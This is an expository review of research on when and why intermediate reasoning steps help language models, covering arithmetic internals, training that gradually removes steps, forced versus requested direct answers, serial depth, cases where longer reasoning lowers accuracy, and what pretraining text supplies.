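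*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly multiplied numbers of up to nine digits. The result is weak evidence about what models can compute without intermediate steps, because the test used seven fixed problems and sanand0 does not state whether the models reasoned before answering.

Small models can learn multiplication partially. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that the smallest Qwen2.5 models did best on products that appear often in web text, which suggests that they had memorised them. Larger models' answers were more often off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, which is the kind of slip people make in long multiplication.

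*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) studied direct answers from models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of problems with two three-digit numbers, but its wrong answers across all the problems were off by an average of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. The Llama and Gemma models in the study did not show this pattern. Qwen3.5-2B had learned to find the approximate size of the answer and some of its exact properties, but not every digit.

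### Removing the steps during training

Deng and colleagues tested directly whether a network could learn to do the written steps internally. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, to multiply with written steps. They then deleted the steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and continued training after each deletion. The table shows this for 12 × 34 = 408. The digits of each number are reversed, so 84 and 063 stand for 48 and 360.

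| Tokens removed | Question | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 × 43 | 84 + 063 | 804 |
| 1 | 21 × 43 | 4 + 063 | 804 |
| 3 | 21 × 43 | 063 | 804 |
| 6 | 21 × 43 | none | 804 |

If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to zₘ the steps, then after s deletions the training minimises

−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

Once s reaches m, no steps remain, and training is the same as ordinary training on answers except that the network starts with different weights. Deng and colleagues removed eight more tokens with each pass through the data. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens, so removing them all took about 31 passes.

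The next table gives accuracy in per cent on problems with two numbers of equal length.

| GPT-2 Small | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers alone, answers directly | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with gradual removal, answers directly | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Trained on steps, writes steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The networks in the first two rows have the same architecture and receive the same input. GPT-2 Small therefore had enough layers to multiply nine-digit numbers directly, but ordinary training had failed to find weights that do so.

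The procedure is fragile. On seven-digit numbers, it failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. It also did much worse when they removed the steps from the right. They suspect that the last steps are harder to absorb because they depend on the earlier ones and few positions remain in which to compute them. Even at eight tokens per pass, one of two runs on nine-digit numbers failed. The two runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training.

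This fragility may explain an older negative result. Nye and colleagues trained models to add with a scratchpad and then trained them to answer directly, with no gradual transition. They saw no significant benefit from the scratchpad training and concluded that the extra information in training was not the only reason scratchpads help. Deng and colleagues tested a different operation, but their results suggest that the abrupt change was at least part of the reason the scratchpad training didn't help.

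Gradual removal also had limits. With two 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some of its written steps. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B scored 38% after training on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written steps. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gained just three points from gradual removal and 46 from writing the steps.

Models can also learn direct multiplication without gradual removal. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter model called MathGLM reached 95% accuracy on four-digit numbers and 90% on five-digit ones after training on many answers of mixed lengths. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing short and long problems.

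### Inside a network that learned to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, investigated what ordinary training fails to learn. They trained two-layer networks from random weights on 80,800 problems that multiplied two four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first. A network trained with gradual removal got every test problem right. One trained on answers alone got about 1% right, although it predicted 81% of the individual digits correctly, and a 12-layer network trained the same way did no better. These failure rates depend on the training, since Deng and colleagues' pretrained model got 29% right with ten times as many examples.

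Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how the network's predictions changed. In the failed network, some question digits had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer. The researchers also tried to calculate the column total Tₖ from the hidden states with a weighted sum. This worked much better for the successful network, so its hidden states contained the totals in an accessible form.

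The successful network split the work between its two layers. In the first layer, each attention head (a part of the layer that selects which positions to read from) picked out one digit from each number, which let the network store information about the two digits' product at the position it was processing. In the second layer, heads collected the products needed for the next digit of the answer.

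The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus smaller products for the carry. The network stored a₂b₀ at the position of b₀, both a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ at the position of b₂, and the products for the carry at the position of the first answer digit. Brauer and colleagues found that larger models use filler positions in a similar way, but this network used the positions of the question and answer tokens.

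Ordinary training never found this arrangement. The failed network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. The leftmost digit is probably easy because the leading digits of the numbers being multiplied usually determine it. A middle digit depends on many products, and getting only some of them right does little to improve the prediction, so, as with parity, the network gets almost no indication of which products to include.

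To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on answers alone but added a second objective. At each answer position, the network also had to predict the column total from the output of two attention heads. If zₖ is that prediction, the quantity to minimise is

prediction loss on the answer + λ × average of (zₖ − Tₖ)²

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Accuracy rose to 99%, although the network never saw a written step. It did still receive intermediate results, as values to predict internally. This is strong evidence that ordinary training failed for lack of a target for those values, and that writing them out is just one way to provide it.

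Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, since a digit of the answer can depend on distant digits of the question. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a row. If the products of binary digits are laid out in a grid, every operation of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Using this layout, a network with 321 parameters learned from numbers of up to 6 bits and then correctly multiplied numbers of 4,096 bits.

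This is less of a counterexample than it seems, because the network in effect had a very long scratchpad. The grid already contains all the digit products, the training gave the correct next state at every step, and the network applied its rule about 4,100 times to multiply the longest numbers. Transformers that Zichao Wei trained on the same grid also learned single steps perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat them on grids larger than those in training.

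### How networks add

Addition is easier than multiplication partly because of how language models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found, as summarised by Bolton and colleagues, that the models place numbers on a helix, a spiral that encodes a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. The models add a and b by combining the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b.

A dial with ten marks shows how this can work. The number 47 points to 7 and 86 points to 6. Turning the dial by seven marks and then by six leaves it at 3, the last digit of 133. In terms of coordinates, a number x corresponds to the angle 2πx/10, and the standard formula

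cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

gives the new position from the old ones. The dial wraps round by itself, so this takes no explicit carrying. Dials with longer cycles can supply the other digits.

Kreitner and colleagues prove that this does not carry over to multiplication. When numbers are represented by dials for different cycles, each dial for a + b depends only on the matching dials for a and b, but a dial for a × b depends on many dials of both numbers. Computing all the dials for a × b is as hard as multiplying polynomials.

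Bai and colleagues found related patterns in their successful network. Its final hidden states arranged the ten digits as two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. Six wave-like terms accounted for a median of 99% of the variation in how those states related to the ten digits, compared with about 56% expected for ten random numbers. The failed network had no obvious pattern.

Even so, large models make mistakes when they add very long numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell with length for all of them except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

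- **Misalignment:** the model adds one number as if its digits were shifted a few places.
- **Close carries:** the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

Misalignment comes partly from how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Close-carry errors looked largely random and independent, so they accumulate with length as errors in a chain of steps do. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. If the model got each one wrong 1% of the time, it would get 86% of such sums right. A model with this error rate has learned roughly the right method but carries it out imprecisely.

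In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model scored between 96.8% and 100% on addition problems with long carry chains, where a carry passes through many columns, and between 65.6% and 73.8% on problems containing carry "distractors". If the models had too little depth for addition, the long chains should have been the hardest problems, but the models could evidently handle them. The long chains were artificially constructed and less varied, which may have made them easier, and the results combine prompts with and without free reasoning.

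### Numbers longer than those in training

Written steps help models with longer numbers, but they do not guarantee a general method. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on numbers of every length up to some limit except one, it had difficulty with the missing length, even though it could add shorter and longer numbers. They conclude that the network had learned a mapping for particular lengths rather than a flexible algorithm.

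One likely reason is that a network can learn where each digit usually is instead of how to find it. Abbe and colleagues got models to add longer numbers using an inductive scratchpad that placed the digits at random positions within a fixed space, with blanks between them, so the network had to look for the next pair of digits.

Deng and colleagues trained a separate network for each number length, using only numbers of that length. Their results show that a network can do the calculation for nine-digit numbers in one pass, but they do not show that such a network could handle ten-digit numbers.

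### Depth, training and amount of work

For numbers of about four to nine digits, the evidence clearly suggests that the obstacle is learning rather than computation. With the right training, 12-layer networks can multiply these numbers directly, and two layers are enough for four digits. This is consistent with theory, since multiplication is in TC0 and so needs only constant depth. The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is also consistent with this explanation, because model depth has grown little in recent years.

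Claims that a network lacks depth need the same scrutiny. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that correctly computed the partial products of 983 × 43, such as 900 × 40, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The network had to add as many as nine numbers without writing subtotals, and the paper attributes the failure to the network having only six layers. But adding a list of numbers parallelises well, so it may not require more layers, and the small network in *Shattered Compositionality* took 60,000 iterations to learn to add four numbers. The six-layer network may have needed more training, or examples with subtotals.

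*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that leading models could add only a few numbers from a list without writing steps, but it likewise notes that a transformer could in theory learn to add them in parallel. The models had similar trouble multiplying a chain of 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of numbers), where writing steps helped substantially.

Any particular network must still run out of room at some length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers involves n² products of digits, which is 16 for four digits, 81 for nine and 10,000 for a hundred. If a network stores each product separately, as Bai and colleagues' did, the number of products grows much faster than the number of positions available to store them. Training might have failed for other reasons, but GPT-2 Small's difficulty with 11 digits may be an early sign of this. The limit would then be how much work the network can do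 in one pass, and more layers or filler might raise it. Written steps avoid this limit by spreading the products over as many passes as they need.

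## On which tasks do steps help, and when do they hurt?

Researchers usually measure the benefit of intermediate steps by subtracting a model's accuracy on direct answers from its accuracy with steps. To get direct answers, most ask the model for the answer alone, but many models write out some reasoning anyway, so the direct score already includes part of the benefit the researchers want to measure.

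### Requested and forced answers

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop models from reasoning in their direct answers. They tested 36 models with steps and with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and usually stopped the model after 16 more tokens.

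When asked for an answer, 29 open-weight models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on both GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. About two thirds of these long answers contained a reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. On the MATH-500 questions that received long answers, the models got 38.0% right with those answers, 46.9% with steps, and 17.7% when forced to answer directly.

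The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, steps raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as answers with steps, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. If w is the share of long answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

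Qwen4-Max gave long answers 79% of the time, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed.

For about one in five pairs of open-weight models, which model gained more from steps depended on whether direct answers were forced or only requested. This choice also affects whether steps seem to help stronger models more. On MATH-500, each extra point of direct accuracy went with 1.07 extra points of gain when answers were forced, but only 0.03 when they were requested. A finding that steps add little to a strong model may therefore mean only that the model was already using them when asked for a direct answer.

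Forcing an answer by starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change the answer for other reasons, though this effect seems small on average. On the MATH-500 questions where requested answers were short, those answers were right 24.3% of the time, compared with 27.9% for forced answers.

### Gains by type of task

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. On average, steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, steps raised average accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

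Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On the MMLU exam, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning steps came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. For the comparison without steps, they asked for immediate answers and checked that, on average, the answer came early in the output. Some models may still have reasoned before answering the harder questions, so the true gains could be larger.

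Another experiment separated choosing a calculation from carrying it out. Models first wrote a short Python program to solve a word problem. The researchers then had the model answer directly, had it work through the program in steps, or ran the program themselves. Answering directly after writing the program gave less than half of the benefit in many cases. Working through it in steps did much better, and running it usually did best. Steps seem to help mainly with carrying out a calculation. The programs also looked like reasoning and added many tokens, so neither feature can explain most of the gain.

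Steps also added little on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, with Ariel and colleagues finding a median gain of 0.7 points. This is not strong evidence against the locality view, because the prompt includes the passages, so the model does not have to join facts from memory.

Results for newer models are mixed. In *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial knowledge, turning on reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across six models. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points. If the models wrote out some steps even with reasoning mode off, these figures understate the benefit of intermediate steps.

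Averages can also hide large gains and losses on individual tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that reasoning mode added just 0.9 points overall for 12 models that take images as input. It added almost 14 points on each of two tasks, but lowered accuracy on a volume task from 29.2% to 20.2%. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning helped models label detailed emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but the results were less consistent on simpler judgements of sentiment. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which covers questions about what other people believe or intend, reasoning models beat similar non-reasoning models on one benchmark but lost every comparison on another.

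### Sorting tasks by serial depth

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether steps help most on tasks that need long chains of dependent operations. The study used three 2024 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and capped most direct answers at 32 or 64 tokens. Steps added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition math problems, but at most 4.6 points on MMLU and the ARC school science questions.

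The comparison between benchmarks is weak evidence for the serial view. Kurtulush chose the depth labels, and an AI judge's agreement with the more detailed labels behind them was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, far below the planned 0.7. Kurtulush calls GSM8K "P-complete", but that term does not apply to a fixed set of short problems. An earlier version of the study reported that steps hurt performance on MMLU and ARC, but that result came from a scoring error.

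Comparisons within a benchmark are more useful because the questions are more alike. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Kurtulush estimated depth by counting marked calculations in GSM8K solutions and equations in MATH.

| Calculations or equations | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
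| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

Accuracy on direct answers fell sharply as the count rose, while accuracy with steps barely changed. The serial view predicts this pattern, but small errors in each internal operation would also produce it. Memorised answers do not explain the gap between direct and step-by-step accuracy on GSM8K, because the gap was about as large when the problems had new names and numbers.

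The first row is harder to explain with the serial view. Steps added more than 40 points even on problems with a single marked calculation or equation, which a 64-layer network should have enough depth to handle. The counts may miss some operations, but the model probably also had trouble turning the question into a calculation without writing out steps.

Kurtulush reports a similar decline for programming tasks, but the figures in that breakdown average 15.9%, which was the model's score when answering directly, before a correction raised it to 62.2%. The breakdown seems to use the uncorrected scores, so it isn't reliable evidence of a decline. On the same tasks, steps lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 74.4% to 45.7%, which Kurtulush cannot explain.

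### When direct answers win

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found tasks on which models did much better without steps. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which combines simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". Each came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model had to decide whether each statement was true.

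They describe groups of statements by depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct stages in the proof, including dead ends from which the proof search had to go back. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, not counting changes of variable names or of the order and grouping of "and" and "or". The four groups were:

- **All statements:** any combination of the connecting words. This is the broadest group.
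- **Implications:** statements that use only "implies". This group is also broad.
- **Membership:** statements of the form "p implies q₁ or q₂ or q₃", which are true only if p is among the options on the right. This is the narrowest group.
- **Pigeonhole:** statements based on the rule that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain two pigeons. Each pigeon may use only certain holes. This group is narrow and by far the deepest.

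Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models either to give the answer directly or to write the proof first. They trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs. The table gives results in per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, except for pigeonhole statements, which used the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Statements | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with proof first | Proof first, no answer given |
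|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Implications | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
| Membership | 100.0 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

Some of these gaps depend on the mix of true and false statements. About 87% of the pigeonhole test statements were false, so always answering "false" would have beaten both models. If true and false statements are weighted equally, the direct model still leads by at least 31 points. The same adjustment cuts the benefit of proofs on implications from about 42 points to between 7 and 11.

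The large pigeonhole gap comes mostly from unfinished attempts. The model gave no answer within the limit of roughly 32,000 tokens about half the time, and Tong and colleagues counted these attempts as wrong. Even when it answered, it correctly rejected only 57.9% of false statements, compared with 80.9% for the direct model.

A statement with a long proof can still be quick to judge. To judge a membership statement, a network only has to look for p in a list, which it can do in parallel. The pigeonhole statements all came from 36 underlying cases with the brackets in different places. Moving brackets within a string of "and"s or "or"s does not change whether a statement is true, so the direct model may have learned to recognise the cases. The results are therefore compatible with the serial view, and they show that steps can hurt when a model has learned to write out a much longer procedure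 than it needs.

Long chains can be reliable. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes three-layer transformers that solved systems of five equations almost perfectly with chains of roughly 500 tokens. Tong and colleagues set a harder test by using proofs longer than those in training.

The effect of depth and breadth was studied mathematically on a simpler task with B separate chains of D symbols. A one-layer network had to decide whether one symbol leads to another. The two symbols were close together in training and further apart in testing. When the correct answer was no, the symbols always came from different chains, so the network only had to tell whether they were in the same chain. The direct model saw just the two symbols, while the other model also saw a list of the remaining symbols in the second symbol's chain.

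The list helped with breadth. With it, accuracy on longer distances stayed high as the number of chains, B, grew, while the direct model's accuracy fell roughly as 1/B². This network ignores word order, so once it has the whole chain, a question about distant symbols resembles one about close symbols.

The list did harm as the chains got longer, because attention averages over more symbols and the relevant one has less influence. The longest chain a network could learn grew in proportion to its width H (the length of its vectors) for the direct model, and to √H for the model with the list. Handling chains twice as long therefore requires doubling the width of the direct model but quadrupling the width of the model with the list.

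The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?*, a summary by two of the researchers, offers this dilution as an explanation for the logic results. The paper is more cautious because the main error on pigeonhole statements was failing to finish, which the theory does not cover.

The experiment also gives little evidence about models that learn their own steps, because Tong and colleagues supplied every training proof, using a search that tried options in a fixed order. Reinforcement learning gives no reward for an attempt that never reaches an answer, so it might teach a model to use a shorter method.

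### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In other studies, some reasoning helped but more hurt. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add lists of numbers with different amounts of work in each step. On problems with 24 additions, a model got 68% right when it did one addition per step and 96% when it did about five. Doing less per step required more steps, which gave errors more chances to accumulate. Reinforcement learning moved the model towards the shorter, more accurate chains.

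The best length also depends on the model. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard competition problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with 14 steps, and the 72-billion-parameter model with four. The largest model's longest solutions were up to 40 points less accurate than its solutions of the best length. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts, using a different theory, that more capable models need shorter chains.

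Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which reasoning models get worse as they reason longer. In one task, the prompt starts with "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers, and its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%.

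Familiar wording caused similar mistakes. In one question, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. Models tried to solve the birthday paradox instead of answering "one". Reasoning also made some models worse at predicting students' grades from their habits. Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving the models a few examples with the correct grades largely fixed this.

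Gema and colleagues set reasoning budgets in some tests, and in others let each model answer five times and ranked the attempts by length. The budget tests are better evidence of whether length does harm, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When the fruit question had five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest, but it did not fall this way when the researchers set the budget. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM8K or other standard arithmetic tests.

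The link between length and error is useful even if length doesn't cause the errors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that choosing the shortest of several attempts at a question, rather than a random one, raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each reasoning step and made them answer, to find correct answers that the models later abandoned. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, one model scored 62.7% without reasoning and 63.0% with it. It would have scored 76.7% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer. The 76.7% also counts any lucky guesses along the way. Luck is unlikely to explain all the abandoned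 answers, since models abandoned correct answers more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier.

### What the four views predict

Most of these losses have causes that the four views do not address directly, such as distraction, accumulated errors or failure to stop. The views differ more clearly on where steps should help.

| View | Where steps should help | What researchers found |
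|---|---|---|
| Serial computation | Tasks where many operations each need the previous result | Direct accuracy fell as calculations were added, while accuracy with steps barely changed. But steps also helped greatly on problems with one marked calculation. |
| Joining separate facts | Questions that combine facts from different documents, unless the prompt supplies them | Steps helped GPT-4o greatly on questions whose facts had probably never appeared together. Gains were tiny on HotpotQA, which supplies the facts. |
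| Easier learning | Tasks where training on answers alone fails to find a general method | Steps helped on varied logic statements, while direct answers won on narrow ones. With gradual removal of steps, small models learned to multiply directly. |
| Form over meaning | Any task where the text resembles useful training examples, even if the steps are wrong | Maze models did better with traces from other mazes. But wrong numbers badly hurt small models on word problems, and writing a program without working through it gave much less benefit than full steps. |

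## What finished text leaves out

One popular explanation of why intermediate steps help starts with what the training text leaves out. A mathematician may spend a week on a proof and publish one page, which includes none of the failed attempts. A model that learns to predict that page gets only a few forward passes to reach each result. *Process vs. Product* makes the general point that language models learn from finished text without access to how the writer produced it.

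 If this is right, intermediate steps may help because they put back work that the training text omits.

The order of a text can hide work too. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Someone who writes "8,633, 89, 97" can pick the primes first and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 before it can predict 89, so predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

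The evidence has other possible explanations. Textbooks, forums and code may already contain enough worked reasoning that a prompt only has to select that kind of text. Or the steps may help for computational reasons and need not resemble anything a writer thought.

### One line of a proof

Suppose a textbook contains the line "Let n be an odd whole number. It follows that n² − 1 is divisible by 8." The words "it follows that" replace a short derivation:

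1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is a multiple of 2.
4. Four times a multiple of 2 is a multiple of 8.

During pretraining, the model receives the textbook's words and cannot add any. It has to assign a probability to "8" without writing these four steps, although it can do some computation at each position after "odd whole number".

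However, the model does not have to succeed. If it splits its probability equally between 2, 4, 8 and 16, its loss on that token is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and training continues. It may also reach 8 in another way, either because it has seen the fact before or by doing something like testing small cases: n = 3 gives 8, n = 5 gives 24, and 8 is the largest number that divides both. Training favours whatever computation predicts the token, so the model need not do the writer's work in a few passes.

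Printing the four steps would show why the result is true, but a derivation seldom shows how the writer found it. The writer may have noticed the pattern in a few examples and only then looked for a reason.

### The case that the reasoning is missing

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that this search is what training text lacks. They accept that a textbook solution in school algebra follows roughly the order in which a person would do the work. For hard problems, they describe the process as

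question → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, answer)

where the z's are thoughts that nobody published and the s's are the printed steps. A model that imitates the printed steps has to do the work of the z's internally, which can be as hard as giving a direct answer to a long calculation.

Xiang and colleagues use a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad as an example. A line turns about one of a set of points until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on. Contestants had to show that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, and the reason for this choice becomes clear only later, so whoever writes the first sentence needs to have the whole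 idea already. Xiang and colleagues note that the solution is easy to find online, while discussions of why the standard approaches fail are rare.

They also found that most models of 2024 wrote solutions to competition problems about as long as people's at every level of difficulty. OpenAI's o1 wrote about as much as people on the easiest problems and far more on harder ones, where its lead in accuracy was generally larger. This suggests that the other models had learned to reproduce printed solutions, including their length. The comparison does not show that o1's extra text resembles what people think while they search for a solution.

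*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct support. In its experiments, a small model learned more mathematics from web text when another model had filled in the missing reasoning.

### The case that enough of it is present

If θ stands for a kind of text, such as a quiz with answers or a worked solution, a model's prediction is roughly

p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(θ | prompt) × p(next token | prompt, θ)

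where the sum runs over all the kinds. After a bare question, kinds of text that answer at once may get most of the weight. "Let's think step by step" would then help by shifting weight towards worked solutions.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, build a theory on a model of this kind. They argue that worked examples in a prompt lead a model to combine small tasks it learned separately in pretraining. They criticise an earlier theory for assuming that the training text already contains similar chains of steps. In their theory, the text only has to contain the separate parts of a chain, which is close to the locality view.

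Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind such reasoning. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, writing out its steps for the latter. To measure a document's influence exactly, the researchers would have had to remove it and train the model again. They estimated the effect instead:

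influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the training loss on x, and f is the log-probability of the model's written response. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training loss. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the weights would shift if x counted slightly more in training, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the response's log-probability.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample contained intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but not in the top 500 documents. This counts against the idea that the models simply looked up each intermediate result.

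The influential documents tended to show methods. For questions asking for the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for slopes in 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question usually influenced its answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

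This is good evidence that models learn procedures from ordinary text. But Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the training data, and they chose tasks that the models already did well. Xiang and colleagues would also expect models to learn how to find a slope, because textbooks explain it.

### Chains of thought without a prompt

If worked reasoning is already among a model's likely continuations, it should be possible to find it without prompting for it. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave pretrained models a bare question and generated a response from each of the ten most probable first tokens. They then kept the response whose final answer had the largest probability gap between the top two candidate tokens.

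In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. Google's PaLM 2 answered $60 when it took its most probable token each time. When it started with its tenth most probable token instead, its response began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct total of $64. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2 Large |
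|---|---|---|
| Most probable token throughout | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Vote over ten random responses | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Prompt that asks for steps | 17.5 | 75.1 |

Ten attempts alone explain only a small part of the gain, since voting over ten random responses helped much less. In the first 100 problems, 88% of the responses chosen for PaLM 2 contained a chain of thought. The model could already write the steps but usually went straight to an answer. This fits the early guess that GPT-3 skipped the steps because people seldom show their working.

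The method became less effective as problems required more steps. On the coin puzzle, it raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that correct chains were common when a solution needed one or two steps and harder to find when it needed three or more. Pretraining had evidently supplied short chains of reasoning more reliably than long ones.

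### Where checking and backtracking come from

Long reasoning also requires habits such as noticing a mistake and trying something else. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied these habits with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, they can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, started at a similar level. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

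Before this training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed these habits, after which reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Fine-tuning on chains that were empty or full of placeholder tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so the gain did not come from the extra length. Reinforcement learning could correct the wrong answers later but, as the learnability view predicts, it needed a model that already wrote useful steps.

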